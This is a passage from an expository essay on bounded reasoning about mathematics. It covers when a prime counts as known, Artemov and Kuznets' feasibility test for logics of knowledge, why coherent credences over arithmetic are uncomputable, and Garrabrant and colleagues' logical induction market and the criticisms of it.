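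Call this number p. Nobody would accept "the first prime after p" as a new record, even though the phrase refers to exactly one number and a short program could find it. The number exists because there are infinitely many primes. The program would test p + 2, p + 4 and so on, and a nineteenth-century theorem guarantees that the search would end before 2p.

Aaronson thinks we can know a prime without being able to print its digits. If someone proved that 2ᵏ − 1 was prime for some gigantic k, mathematicians would call it a known prime even if no computer on Earth could store the digits. He suggests that the difference between this prime and the next one, which we would not call known, lies in the algorithms we have. Given k, a program can write out 2ᵏ − 1, which is k ones in a row in binary, in a number of steps proportional to its length. We have no algorithm that provably finds the first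 prime after 2ᵏ − 1 in a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of the length.

Computers can check whether a number is prime in polynomial time. The obstacle is that nobody can prove that a prime will turn up soon after p. Roughly one number in 94 million is prime around p, so a search would probably need tens or hundreds of millions of tests. Harald Cramér conjectured that the gap between consecutive primes of n binary digits is never more than about n², which here is about 2 × 10¹⁶. If someone proved the conjecture, the first prime after p would count as known by Aaronson's standard, although nobody would have written down its digits.

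The Riemann hypothesis, a statement about how the primes are distributed, gives a much weaker limit on the gap, about n times the square root of 2ⁿ. According to International Business Times' *Claude May Have Solved A 167-Year Math Mystery* (2026), the hypothesis now has a proof, which leading mathematicians say checks out. But for a prime the size of p, that limit has about 20.5 million digits, so the first prime after p is still not a known prime.

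By this standard, what we know can depend on what we have proved about an algorithm as well as on how fast it runs. The obvious search for the next prime may well be fast enough to qualify, but no one has proved that it is. Requiring proof seems reasonable in mathematics, where a "known" number is one that people can vouch for. Like "the first prime after p", "the colour of the centre cell in row 10⁹" picks out one answer that a short program would find, but no one has shown how to get the colour quickly from the row number.

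### Knowledge with a justification attached

Artemov and Kuznets (2014), in *Logical omniscience as infeasibility*, use complexity theory to test logics of knowledge. They begin by comparing tic-tac-toe with chess. An average adult can learn a strategy that never loses at tic-tac-toe, together with a proof that it works. Nobody has managed this for chess. Models based on impossible worlds, awareness or lists of known sentences can represent a player who doesn't know such a strategy, but not how much work finding one would take, so they treat the two games alike.

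Artemov and Kuznets compare the length of the statement "the agent knows F" with the difficulty of proving F. They propose two versions of the test:

- **Weak test.** Whenever the logic establishes that the agent knows F, there is a proof of F whose length is at most a fixed power of the length of the statement "the agent knows F".
- **Strong test.** A polynomial-time algorithm can construct a proof of F from that statement.

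They use the length of the whole statement because F alone may give no help. People could state Fermat's Last Theorem for centuries before anyone could prove it. By contrast, the computer proof of the four colour theorem contains everything another computer needs to verify the result. If a claim to know the theorem included this proof, the claim would be very long, but it would also show how to obtain the knowledge.

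Standard logics of knowledge almost certainly fail both tests. In these logics the agent knows every logical truth, and "the agent knows F" is one symbol longer than F. To pass the weak test, such a logic would need a short proof of every logical truth, including those a truth table can establish. The existence of these proofs would imply that NP = co-NP, which most complexity theorists doubt. To pass the strong test, the logic would also need a fast way to find the proofs, which would imply that P = NP. Duc's logic, in which an agent knows F after some unspecified effort, has the same problem, because the statement that the agent knows F is equally short however much effort F takes.

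Artemov and Kuznets solve this by adding information to the claim. For example, the logical truth "if it is raining, then it is raining" has a five-line proof in one common system with two axioms for "if". The proof uses axiom 1 twice, axiom 2 once, and two steps of inference.

| What the claim includes | In this example | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Only that the agent knows F | "known" | Fails both tests, unless NP = co-NP |
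| The number of steps | "known in 5 steps" | Passes the weak test if we measure proofs in lines |
| How the steps fit together | ((axiom, axiom), axiom) | Passes the weak test even if we count every symbol |
| Which axioms the proof uses | ((axiom 2, axiom 1), axiom 1) | Passes the strong test |

The number of steps counts in full towards the length of the claim, so a claim to know F in a million steps is a million units longer than F. The last row is a form of justification logic, in which every claim to knowledge includes a term that records the reasoning behind it. A program can rebuild the proof from this term without guessing.

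Artemov and Kuznets leave knowledge based on further assumptions to future work, so applying their test to Rule 30 requires treating the rule and the starting row as axioms. Suppose that, in some logic, anyone with these axioms knows the colour of the centre cell in every row t. Adding a digit to t makes the claim one character longer but a cell-by-cell proof about a hundred times longer, so the logic fails the weak test unless much shorter proofs exist. To pass the strong test, a claim to know the colour in row 10⁹ would have to include enough information to reconstruct a proof quickly. If the only proof is the cell-by-cell one, the claim would have to be enormous, and a person who stopped at row 4 would not have the justification it requires.

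This standard excludes some of what people ordinarily call knowledge. For example, someone who looks up a cell in Wolfram's published list learns its value but cannot reconstruct the calculation. Artemov and Kuznets discuss a similar case, in which a child has learned a tic-tac-toe strategy by rote. They say the child is relying on trust in the teacher rather than on the child's own reasoning.

They also acknowledge that finding a justification for a given F may be infeasible, even in a logic that passes both tests. The strong test guarantees only that an agent who already has the justification can quickly turn it into a proof. An agent who starts with only the theorem may still face the same search as before.

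## Why a coherent probability over arithmetic cannot be computed, 2013 to 2026

Artemov and Kuznets measured how much work it takes to justify a claim to knowledge. We can similarly ask how much computing an agent would have to do to hold coherent credences about everything its program does. The agent can find the value of a single cell of Rule 30 by running the program. But perhaps no finite run can settle whether the centre column ever starts repeating a block, and no algorithm can supply coherent credences about all such questions.

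Logicians study this problem in the language of arithmetic, because any statement about what a program does can be translated into a statement about whole numbers. Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for that language, can prove the output of any program that stops, since a record of the run can serve as the proof. A coherent agent who is certain of the axioms must therefore give credence 1 to the output of every program that stops, as Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues (2016) point out in *Inductive Coherence*. The agent can still be uncertain about questions the axioms don't settle, such as whether certain programs run for ever.

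### Gaifman's condition

The usual axioms of probability are weak when a statement covers infinitely many cases. Suppose someone is certain that toss 0 of a coin lands tails, that toss 1 lands tails, and so on for every toss, yet has a credence of one half that some toss lands heads. The axioms allow this, because no finite number of tails contradicts "some toss lands heads". The logician Haim Gaifman proposed a condition that excludes it. Gaifman (1964), in *Concerning measures in first order calculi*, introduced the idea, which for whole numbers comes to this:

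P(some n has the property) = the limit, as k grows, of P(at least one of 0, 1, ..., k has the property)

In the example, the probability on the right is 0 for every k, so the credence that some toss lands heads must also be 0. For a fair coin, the probabilities on the right are 1/2, 3/4, 7/8 and so on, and their limit is 1.

Gaifman and Snir (1982), in *Probabilities Over Rich Languages, Testing and Randomness*, applied the condition to a language that contains arithmetic and symbols for empirical facts, such as how a coin lands. They considered only possible worlds in which the numbers are 0, 1, 2 and so on, so only the empirical facts vary. Along with Gaifman's condition and the usual axioms of probability, they required any sentence true in all these worlds to have probability 1. Since arithmetic is the same in every world, each sentence of pure arithmetic has probability 1 if true and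 0 if false. Anyone who met these conditions would therefore know, for example, whether the centre column of Rule 30 ever starts repeating.

Gaifman's condition is attractive because it helps people learn general laws from instances. Suppose someone has credence 0.1 that all ravens are black, and otherwise treats each raven's colour as a coin toss. Their credence that the first ten ravens are black is 0.1 + 0.9/1024, or about 0.101. After they see ten black ravens, their credence in the law is 0.1 divided by that number, or about 0.99. If they had treated every raven as a coin toss, their credence in the law would have been 0, and no number of black ravens could have raised it.

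Hutter, Ng and colleagues (2012), in *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic*, proved that a single prior (a set of credences held before any evidence) can learn all such laws, provided that each law is true in some world where the language can name everything that matters. They list every sentence that is true in at least one such world and choose one of those worlds for each sentence. They give the chosen worlds weights of 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on, which add up to 1. The probability of a sentence is the total weight of the chosen worlds where it is true. Every sentence on the list therefore starts with a probability above 0, and Gaifman's condition ensures that the probability of a law approaches 1 as we check more and more instances without finding an exception.

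This recipe is not an algorithm, because no program can decide which sentences belong on the list. Hutter and colleagues do not settle how to approximate it in practice. Gaifman and Snir had already shown that a prior needs a more complex definition to leave open wider classes of hypotheses.

### Credences that match every truth

The philosopher Hilary Putnam wanted a theory of inductive reasoning with a language rich enough for science and probabilities that a machine could compute. Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026), in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, show that these aims conflict. If an agent obeys Gaifman's condition and gives credence 1 to every theorem of Peano arithmetic, it must also give credence 1 to every arithmetical truth, including those Peano arithmetic cannot prove.

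An example is the claim that the centre column of Rule 30 repeats a block of seven colours from row 1,000 onwards. If the claim is false, a finite run will reach a row that breaks the pattern, so Peano arithmetic refutes the claim and its credence is 0. If the claim is true, Peano arithmetic can prove, for each k, that no row up to k breaks the pattern. The credence that one of those rows breaks it is then 0 for every k. By Gaifman's condition, the credence that any row breaks it is also 0, so the claim has credence 1.

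The claim that the column repeats some block from some row onwards is true if at least one claim with a particular block length and starting row is true. Each of these specific claims has credence 1 if true and 0 if false, so by Gaifman's condition the general claim does too. Repeating the argument extends this result to longer combinations of "every" and "some", and so to every sentence of arithmetic.

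Alfred Tarski proved in the 1930s that no formula in the language of arithmetic picks out exactly the true sentences of arithmetic. A formula that defined these credences would pick them out, because the true sentences are those with credence 1. The credences are therefore not definable in arithmetic, which is a much stronger result than uncomputability. For example, no program can decide which programs halt, but a formula of arithmetic can define the set of programs that do.

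Gaifman and Snir knew about this obstacle. They called a probability definable if a formula gives its values for simple empirical sentences, such as "toss 5 lands heads and toss 6 lands tails", because those values determine all the others. Mercier and colleagues object that this definition leaves out arithmetic, even though arithmetic was the reason for choosing a rich language. It also leaves out all facts about what a known program does, because those facts are arithmetical.

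To allow for doubt, we have to give up Gaifman's condition. Mercier and colleagues prove that this condition follows from the other axioms if every world contains only the ordinary numbers, so we also need worlds where the axioms of Peano arithmetic are true but there are extra numbers larger than all the ordinary ones. In such a world, the column could repeat a block through every ordinary row and then break the pattern in a row numbered by one of the extra numbers. A coherent agent can treat this world as possible unless Peano arithmetic proves that the pattern never breaks.

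### Why no algorithm is enough

Even without Gaifman's condition, coherent credences are not computable. Suppose that an algorithm takes any sentence of arithmetic and returns its credence as accurately as we like. Suppose also that the credences are coherent and that every theorem of Peano arithmetic has credence 1. Mercier and colleagues prove that this is impossible by using the algorithm to build a set of sentences:

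1. List all the sentences of arithmetic, and start with an empty set.
2. Take the next sentence on the list, S. Let C be the statement that everything in the set so far is true. (At the start there is nothing in the set, so C has credence 1.)
3. The credences in "C and S" and "C and not S" add up to the credence in C, which is above 0. At least one of them must therefore be above 0. Compute both more and more accurately until one is definitely above 0.
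4. If that one is "C and S", add S to the set. Otherwise add "not S". Then return to step 2.

The procedure only has to find a credence above 0, and one always exists. It can therefore use approximations, even though they can never confirm that a credence is exactly 0.

For every sentence S, the finished set contains either S or "not S", and a program can find out which by running the procedure far enough. The set is consistent, because a contradiction would involve only finitely many of its sentences, and their joint credence would then be 0. It also contains every theorem of Peano arithmetic, because the negation of a theorem has credence 0 and is never added. The program would therefore answer every yes-or-no question in arithmetic, consistently and in agreement with Peano arithmetic.

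Work by Kurt Gödel and J. Barkley Rosser in the 1930s rules out such a program. If such a program, A, existed, one could write a second program, D, that contains a copy of A and a description of D's own code. D runs A on the sentence "D outputs 1". If A answers yes, D outputs 0, and if A answers no, D outputs 1. D always stops, so Peano arithmetic proves what D outputs, and A's answer contradicts that theorem.

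An algorithm also cannot approximate the credences from below, with estimates that rise towards the right value and are never too high. The credences in S and "not S" add up to 1, so subtracting a rising estimate for "not S" from 1 would give a falling estimate for S. With one estimate approaching from below and the other from above, we could compute the credence in S to any accuracy, which the proof has ruled out.

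Hacking's weakened axioms escape the proof, because they require credence 1 only for theorems that the person has learned.

### Estimates that converge without warning

Coherent credences that don't have to obey Gaifman's condition can still be computable in the limit. This means that an algorithm produces an endless series of estimates for each sentence, and the estimates converge to the right value. The halting question is also computable in the limit. We can run a program and answer "never stops" for as long as it keeps going, then change the answer if it stops. The answer changes at most once and is eventually right for every program. But while the answer is still "never stops", we can't tell whether it will change.

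Mercier and colleagues use a construction that goes back to Solomon Feferman's work in 1960. It goes through a list of sentences in order, accepting each one unless the axioms and the sentences already accepted refute it, and otherwise accepting its negation. No program can always tell when there is no refutation, but a program can assume there is none until it finds one, then reverse that decision and redo all the later ones. Each decision changes only finitely often, so every sentence ends up with credence 1 or 0. An agent with these credences would be certain about everything, in some cases only because of the order of the list. Mercier and colleagues get less extreme credences by averaging several such constructions that start from different empirical assumptions.

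*Inductive Coherence* describes another method, based on a 2012 proposal by Abram Demski. The method generates random programs and treats each one's output as a list of sentences. It accepts the list if it is consistent with the axioms and everything accepted so far, and otherwise discards it. The credence in a sentence is the chance that this process eventually accepts it. If a 20-bit program prints a single sentence that Peano arithmetic does not refute, the credence in that sentence is at least 1/2²⁰, or about one in a million, because the program has that chance of being generated first.

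However long we run any of these methods, we don't know how close an estimate is to its final value, or even whether it is too high or too low. Statisticians also use methods that are exact only in the limit, but they usually know how fast the error shrinks. A random poll of 10,000 voters, for example, will be within about one percentage point of the true figure 95 times out of 100. No program can give a similar guarantee for coherent credences. If a program could tell us how long to wait before each estimate was within a given distance of its final value, we could compute the credences by waiting that long, and they are not computable.

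Mercier and colleagues conclude that credences of this kind are as useless to us as undefinable ones, since "a miss here is as good as a mile". This is fair if we know only that the estimates converge. Garrabrant and colleagues note that a method can assign arbitrary values to a claim about a computation until the method has run it. It could give credence 0.99 to "the centre cell of row 10⁹ is white" for 30 years, switch to black when the run ends, and still be coherent in the limit. Estimates could be useful earlier if they also had to meet some standard before they converged.

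### True statements with credence near 0

Credences that are computable in the limit also cannot do all the learning that Hutter and colleagues wanted. Will Sawin and Demski proved this in 2013 at a workshop of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit research group, and MIRI's *New report* (2014) summarises the result. It concerns statements of two forms:

| Form | What it says | Example from Rule 30 |
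| --- | --- | --- |
| "Every" | Every number passes a test that a finite calculation can carry out | The centre column repeats a block of seven colours from row 1,000 onwards |
| "Every–some" | For every number, there is some other number such that the pair passes a test of this kind | The centre column never settles into repeating a block |

The claim that the column never settles is an "every–some" statement because it means that for every block length and starting row, some later row breaks the pattern. Sawin and Demski assumed that the credences have some plausible coherence properties and that the credence in each true "every" statement converges to 1, as it should for an agent that learns from instances. They proved that some true "every–some" statements must then have credences arbitrarily close to 0.

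Each false "every–some" statement has a counterexample. The claim that it is a counterexample is a true "every" statement, so its credence is 1. That claim implies that the "every–some" statement is false, so the latter has credence 0. Now suppose that all true "every–some" statements had a credence of at least 0.01. The algorithm's estimates would eventually stay above 0.005 for each true one and below 0.005 for each false one, so the algorithm would sort true from false in the limit. Logicians had already proved that no algorithm can do this for all "every–some" statements. Some true ones must therefore have a credence below 0.01, and the same argument works for any smaller positive threshold.

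The theorem does not identify which statements receive low credence, so it gives no reason to expect a low credence for the statement about Rule 30. It does not apply to Demski's method, which does not meet its first assumption. If a pattern never breaks but Peano arithmetic cannot prove this, the method always assigns nonzero credence to the claim that the pattern breaks. Gaifman's condition would require credence 1 for the true statements of both forms, but then no algorithm could produce the credences, even in the limit.

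### Questions that a finite run settles

None of these results prevents an agent from having coherent credences about what a program does in a stated number of steps. Mercier and colleagues acknowledge that credences can be computable if every "some" and "every" in the language has a stated upper limit, but they reject this restriction as far too severe for a theory of scientific reasoning. Even with it, we can ask what colour any numbered cell of Rule 30 is, or whether most of the first billion centre cells are black. Peano arithmetic settles all these questions, so the worlds with extra numbers don't affect them.

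An agent can therefore be coherent about such questions by running the program and giving credence 1 to the result. Ada can do this for the centre cells up to row 999, but to be coherent about row 1,000 she would have to exceed her budget or guess correctly.

To be coherent here, an agent must run the program, unless it knows a shortcut such as the formula for Rule 150. No shortcut works for every program, as a variation on program D shows. Suppose a method could always answer "does this program output 1 within t steps?" in t/2 steps. We could then write a program that takes a number t, applies the method to its own run on t, and outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. For large t, this program finishes within t steps, so the method is wrong about it. This argument applies only to programs written to defeat a particular method. Rule 30 was not written that way, so Wolfram's suspicion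 that it has no real shortcut would need a separate proof.

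## Logical induction, 2016 to 2026

In 2016, Garrabrant and colleagues proposed a standard that applies to credences before they converge. It is a weaker version of the Dutch book argument, since the bettor needs protection only from bookmakers who can work out their bets in a feasible amount of time. The bettor may also lose money for a while, as long as the losses do not grow without limit.

### A market in sentences

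The theory describes a market that opens once a day. A slow deductive process supplies it with a list of theorems. The list is finite on any given day, and the process adds theorems but never removes them. In the standard example, the list for day n contains every theorem that has a proof in Peano arithmetic of at most n characters.

Each day the agent sets a price between $0 and $1 for every sentence. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 75 cents expresses a credence of 0.75. The agent has to buy and sell at its own prices. Garrabrant and colleagues compare the prices to a spreadsheet in which the agent fills in one column a day. This separates what the agent believes now from what it could still work out. For example, most people know at once that 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 is even, but they would have to count if there were fifteen ones.

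The traders are programs. On day n, a trader decides how many shares of each sentence to buy or sell, given the history of prices. It must compute its strategy in time polynomial in n itself, not in the number of digits in n, so traders get more time every day, and on day n a trader has time to compute row n of Rule 30.

What a trader's shares are worth depends on which sentences are true, and often nobody knows this yet. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore value the shares in every world that the published theorems leave open. A world here is any assignment of true and false that obeys the truth tables for "and", "or" and "not" and makes all the published theorems true. As in Hacking's account, some of these worlds are impossible and will drop out when later theorems appear. The criterion is then:

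A trader exploits the prices if its net worth has a lower limit but no upper limit across all days and all the worlds open on each day. A logical inductor is a sequence of prices that no polynomial-time trader exploits.

Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" is 50 cents every day, and the theorem appears on day 10. A trader that buys one share a day is never down more than $5, and from day 10 it gains 50 cents a day forever, so these prices fail the test.

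A trader can also profit from sentences that nobody will ever settle. Suppose Peano arithmetic proves "A or B" but can neither prove nor refute A or B separately. A trader buys ten shares of A at 20 cents and ten of B at 30 cents, for $5 in total. Once "A or B" appears on the list, at least one of the two is true in every open world, so the shares are worth at least $10.

An agent can pass the test even if its prices are incoherent every day. On any given day, Garrabrant and colleagues' algorithm assigns a price of 0 to all but finitely many sentences, including most theorems.

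### Sevens in pi

Late digits of pi show how the criterion leads to a sensible credence. Garrabrant and colleagues often state the result for "the nth digit of pi is a 7". Taken literally, this claim is too easy, because a trader can compute the nth digit by day n. Their formal example therefore uses digits whose positions grow extremely fast. Positions that double every day are enough here, so the claim for day n will be "the 2ⁿth digit of pi is 7". Writing down the position takes only about n binary digits, but no known method finds the digit in time polynomial in n.

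Suppose the agent prices each day's claim at 3 cents, and 10 per cent of the claims are true. A trader that buys 1,000 shares, one in each of 1,000 claims, pays $30. About 100 of the shares end up worth $1, so the trader gains about $70, or 7 cents a share. If the price were 15 cents, the trader could sell shares instead and gain about 5 cents on each.

The trader also has to limit its risk. A share pays out only when the deductive process settles the digit, which may take a very long time. If the trader bought a share every day, unsettled shares would pile up, and its net worth would fall without limit in worlds where they were all worthless. The trader in Garrabrant and colleagues' proof therefore never holds more than one unsettled share. It checks which of its claims the process has settled and buys again when the limit allows. An early run of bad luck costs it a finite amount, which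 later gains make up.

So the price on day n cannot stay below 10 cents, or keep returning to 3 cents, without giving this trader unlimited profits. It also cannot stay above 10 cents, and must converge to 10 cents as n grows.

All this assumes that no feasible method predicts the digits better. If some rule picked out an endless series of days on which 30 per cent of the digits were 7s, a trader could buy at 10 cents only on those days and gain an average of 20 cents a share. Garrabrant and colleagues call a sequence of claims pseudorandom, relative to the agent, if no feasible rule, even one that uses the agent's own prices, can pick out days on which the claims are true more or less often than they are overall. The digits of pi appear to meet this condition, but nobody has proved that they do.

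The same reasoning applies to cellular automata like Rule 30.

| Claim that the agent prices on day n | Work needed to settle it | Price on day n, for large n |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The centre cell of row n of Rule 30 is black | About n² updates | Near $1 if it is black, near $0 if it is white |
| The centre cell of row 2ⁿ of Rule 30 is black | About 4ⁿ updates, if there is no shortcut | Near 50 cents, if the colours are pseudorandom and half are black |
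| The cell next to the centre in line 2ⁿ of Rule 150 is black | Counting the n zeros at the end of a binary number | Near $1 if n is odd, near $0 if n is even |

Hacking's rules allow an agent to hold a credence of 0.99 that a distant cell is black, for every such cell. The logical induction criterion does not, because an agent that priced all these claims at 99 cents would lose about 49 cents a share to anyone who kept selling.

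### How to find the prices

It is not obvious that any computable prices could be safe from exploitation by every trader. One problem is that traders react to the prices, so the agent has to account for their reactions when it sets prices. For example, a trader could profit at any price on the sentence "the price of this sentence today is below 50 cents" by buying it whenever the price was below 50 cents and selling it otherwise.

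Garrabrant and colleagues avoid this by requiring the number of shares in an order to vary continuously with the prices. A trader that buys at 40 cents and sells at 60 must then have some price in between at which it does neither. Their algorithm uses this to set each day's prices in three stages:

1. List the traders. The list contains every pair of a program and a polynomial time limit. If the program fails to produce a valid order in time, it trades nothing that day. Every polynomial-time trader appears somewhere on the list, and trader number k starts trading on day k.
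2. Cap their budgets. For each trader, make one copy that can lose at most $1, another that can lose at most $2, and so on. Scale down the orders of trader k's copy with budget b by a factor of 2 to the power k + b, and add all the scaled orders together. The result is a single large trader, the firm. Between them, all the copies can lose at most $2.
3. Look for prices at which the firm can gain almost nothing in any world.

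The last stage uses Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which guarantees that any continuous rule for turning one set of prices between 0 and 1 into another leaves at least one set unchanged. The rule here raises each price by the number of shares the firm would buy or lowers it by the number it would sell, then sets any result below 0 to 0 and any result above 1 to 1.

Suppose there is only one sentence, and the firm would buy 0.3 − x/2 shares at a price of x dollars. At 20 cents it would buy 0.2 of a share, so the rule moves the price up to 40 cents. At 80 cents it would sell 0.1 of a share, so the rule moves the price down to 70 cents. At 60 cents the firm does not trade, so the price stays the same. If the firm wanted to buy at every price, the rule would push the price up to $1, and nobody can profit by buying at $1.

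A computer may not be able to find such prices exactly, so the algorithm searches through fractions until it finds prices at which the firm can gain at most 50 cents on day 1, 25 cents on day 2, 12.5 cents on day 3 and so on. The firm's total gains therefore stay below $1. If any polynomial-time trader could exploit these prices, one of its copies would have a large enough budget to exploit them too. That copy's scaled profits would grow without limit, while the other copies could lose no more than $2, so the firm's profits would also grow without limit. Since the firm's profits stay below $1, no polynomial-time trader can exploit the prices.

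The algorithm does not need to understand arithmetic. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that it could receive the basic sentences as mere numbers, in messages such as "#92305 or #19666 is true".

### What the agent learns about programs

The price of each sentence converges, because a trader could profit forever from a price that kept swinging between, say, 40 and 60 cents. The final prices are coherent, but earlier methods achieve this too. Garrabrant and colleagues' more useful results concern prices on day n, long before the deductive process has proved or disproved the sentences.

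Suppose a slow program outputs 0, 1 or 2 on every input, but nobody can prove this in general. For any particular n, the claim "the output on input n is 0, 1 or 2" is provable, because the run eventually stops. The run might take longer than the age of the universe, but writing the claim down takes almost no time. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the claim's price on day n converges to $1 as n grows. If the price kept dropping to 95 cents, a trader could buy a share, wait for the proof, collect 5 cents and start again. Garrabrant and colleagues compare the agent that sets the prices to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who came to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after checking enough of them.

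The agent also learns how different claims are related. On day n, its prices for "the output is 0", "the output is 1" and "the output is 2" add up to nearly $1, even if it can't tell which is true. If a second program prints "error" only on inputs where the first outputs 0, the agent learns to price "the output is 0" at least as high as "the second program prints 'error'".

These results also apply to halting. If a feasible method generates an endless list of programs that all stop, the price of "program n stops" on day n approaches $1 as n grows, however long the programs run. If the programs all provably run forever, that price approaches $0.

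A program that never stops is harder to deal with when the axioms cannot prove that it never stops. One example is a program that searches the centre column of Rule 30 for 1,000 black cells in a row. In a random column, the search would succeed after roughly 2¹⁰⁰⁰ rows. Suppose that it never succeeds and that Peano arithmetic cannot prove this. The price of "the search succeeds" then stays above $0 for ever. If it approached $0, a trader could buy one share at 50 cents or less, another at 25, another at 12.5 and so on. The trader would spend no more than $1 in total, and in some open world every share would be worth $1. But the agent does learn not to wait, because for any computable function f, however fast it grows, the price of "the search succeeds within f(n) steps" on day n approaches $0.

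The agent can also have credences about its future credences. It expects a later credence to equal its present one on average, as in the example based on Garber's theory. If it now prices "the cell is black" at 50 cents and expects to have finished a run by next month, it must give roughly even chances to the price then being $1 or $0. Roughly speaking, if the agent supposes that its later credence in a claim will be at least 0.95, its present credence in the claim, given that supposition, is at least 0.95.

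Claims about the agent's own prices are an exception to simple self-trust. For example, the sentence "The price of this sentence on day n is below 80 cents" has a price that converges to 80 cents. The price gets so close to 80 cents that no feasible trader can profit from guessing which side it is on.

An agent that doesn't yet know which program generates its world can use the same prices to predict its observations. Garrabrant and colleagues add symbols that the axioms leave unconstrained, such as one for each future reading of an instrument. They prove that the final price of any sentence the axioms don't refute is at least some constant divided by 2^k, where k is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs the sentence. Patterns that a short program can produce therefore keep a non-negligible price unless the evidence rules them out.

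### How good the prices are at a given time

All these results guarantee that prices eventually come within any given margin of error and stay there, but not when this happens. Garrabrant and colleagues also prove that no algorithm could compute a deadline for every theorem. Suppose one could, so that each theorem's price was certain to stay above 99 cents after its deadline, above 99.9 cents after a later one, and so on. For any sentence, we could then search for a proof while also looking for a day on which the price missed one of these deadlines. If the sentence is a theorem, we would find a proof. If not, its price converges to something below $1, so it would eventually miss a deadline. Either way we would learn whether the sentence is provable, which no algorithm can decide for all sentences.

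The criterion also does not constrain the prices on any particular day. Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of a logical inductor whose prices on day 23 are all changed to $0. It is still a logical inductor, because the traders can make only a finite profit from one bad day, or even from a million. So an agent can satisfy the criterion and still have, on day 30, a credence of 0.99 that the centre cell of row 2³⁰ is white, for no reason.

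We can try to get around this by treating the claim as part of a larger family, as Aaronson did with questions. "The program outputs 17 on input 32" belongs to the sequence "the program outputs 17 on input n" and also to "the program outputs n on input 32". The theorems apply to both of these infinite sequences, but none of them rules out an error on one particular member.

Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, suggests applying logical induction to a game that two programs play once, each after reading the other's code. One simple program cooperates only if it finds a proof, up to some maximum length, that the other will cooperate. It has no intermediate degrees of confidence, which an agent facing an unfamiliar program may need before it has found a proof. Logical induction would instead assign a probability to the other program cooperating. The theorems give good reason to trust such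 probabilities over a long series of similar opponents, but they guarantee nothing about a single opponent at the time the game is played.

The guarantees for the digits of pi would also take a very long time to have any effect. Suppose the deductive process settles the claim for day n on about day 2ⁿ. A trader that holds only one share at a time, starting on day 1, can buy again on days 2, 4, 16 and 65,536, and then on a day whose number has nearly 20,000 digits. Garrabrant and colleagues note that they chose their traders to keep the proofs simple, and cleverer ones would profit sooner. But any trader with limited risk has to wait for some of its bets to pay out.

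The algorithm's proof also indicates how long the delay could be. The firm gains less than $1, and the other copies can lose at most $2 between them, so trader k's copy with budget b must earn less than 3 × 2ᵏ⁺ᵇ dollars over all time. For the first trader on the list with a budget of $1, that limit is $12, or about 170 shares at 7 cents each. For the hundredth trader with the same budget, it is about 8 × 10³⁰ dollars, or 10³² shares. The price might improve much earlier, but the proof does not guarantee this. The limit therefore depends heavily on the order of the list, which is arbitrary.

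Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical" and its running time "abysmal". It finds each day's prices by brute-force search, and to test one candidate it may have to check every combination of true and false for the sentences the firm is trading. 100 independent sentences have about 10³⁰ combinations. Garrabrant and colleagues leave open how much running time an inductor needs to converge at a given speed.

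They also concede that there is no way to direct the algorithm's effort towards a question that matters, such as row 10⁹ when someone has to bet on it tomorrow. Savage's question about the cost of thinking therefore remains. The algorithm also does little to solve the problem of old evidence. It gets better at finding patterns in data it already has, but it comes up with theories only by trying every feasible method in turn, which does not explain how Einstein found his.

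*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) says that logical inductors avoid a mistake in many earlier models, which treat the output of an unfinished computation as if it were random. But it notes that the theory sets no upper limit on what a reasoner with limited resources can do and does not estimate how much computation a task needs. We therefore cannot use the theory to determine which rows of Rule 30 should be uncertain for Ada and which for Ben, who has a larger computing budget.

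### An ideal that no feasible agent can reach

Some critics doubt that faster convergence would be enough. A commenter on *Embedded World-Models*, a 2018 post about agents that are part of the world they reason about, objected to a class of theories that includes logical induction. These theories start with a set of strategies that an agent could carry out, then define the ideal as a search through the whole set for the strategies that do best. That search takes too long to be in the set itself.

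Any agent that someone builds will be a single member of the set. If averaging several predictions or preferring simple hypotheses is a good idea, some feasible strategies already do it. The ideal adds the advantage of doing these things on a scale that no agent can manage. The commenter compares this to describing a strong chess player as an approximation to the rule "consult all possible chess players, then weight their moves by past performance", even though the player, who may make similar moves, isn't consulting anyone.

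No cleverer algorithm could close the gap in logical induction, because an agent that is safe from all polynomial-time traders must take longer than polynomial time to set its prices. If it could compute its prices in polynomial time, a trader could do the same calculation and find out whether "the price of this sentence today is below 50 cents" is true. The trader could buy a share when the sentence was true and sell one when it was false, gaining at least 50 cents each time. This would not break the continuity rule, because the trader would place a fixed order that didn't depend on the listed price.

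One reply in the discussion disagrees, using chess as an example. A program that searched every line of play to the end would play perfectly, but the search would take far too long. A program that searches a few moves ahead and then estimates who is winning plays quite well, and its designers got the idea from the perfect search. Garrabrant and colleagues hope their algorithm will likewise lead to practical ones. They note that Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction is uncomputable, yet many successful statistical methods share its basic idea of consulting many predictors, rewarding the accurate ones and penalising complexity. They suggest trying a small market of very fast traders in some limited field, with approximate prices, and say that only experiment can show whether it would work.

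The critic answered that many different methods approach the same ideal, and that the ideal doesn't explain why some of them do well when cut short. The critic illustrated this with series for pi. For example, after ten terms, 4 − 4/3 + 4/5 − 4/7 + ... gives 3.04, while 3 + 4/(2 × 3 × 4) − 4/(4 × 5 × 6) + ... gives 3.142. Both converge to pi, so the difference must come from the series themselves.

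This is a strong argument against using the algorithm as a design for a practical agent, but a weaker one against the criterion, because each trader in the criterion is a feasible program. If an agent keeps pricing claims at 3 cents when 10 per cent of them come true, we can describe a trader that profits from this, and the agent can correct the fault even if other traders could still exploit it. The set of traders is also adjustable. Garrabrant and colleagues observe that a stricter time limit for traders would give a faster but less capable inductor.

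### From prices to decisions

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) applies a similar idea to choices. Its agent faces an endless series of decisions. Each time, it picks one of a finite number of options, estimates the reward it will get, and then receives a reward between 0 and 1. It never finds out what rewards the other options would have given.

In place of traders there are hypotheses. For each decision, a hypothesis recommends an option and promises a reward. The agent considers some fixed set of hypotheses, such as all those it could compute within a given time limit, and it has to meet two conditions:

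- **No overestimation.** In the long run, the agent's estimates are not higher on average than the rewards it receives.
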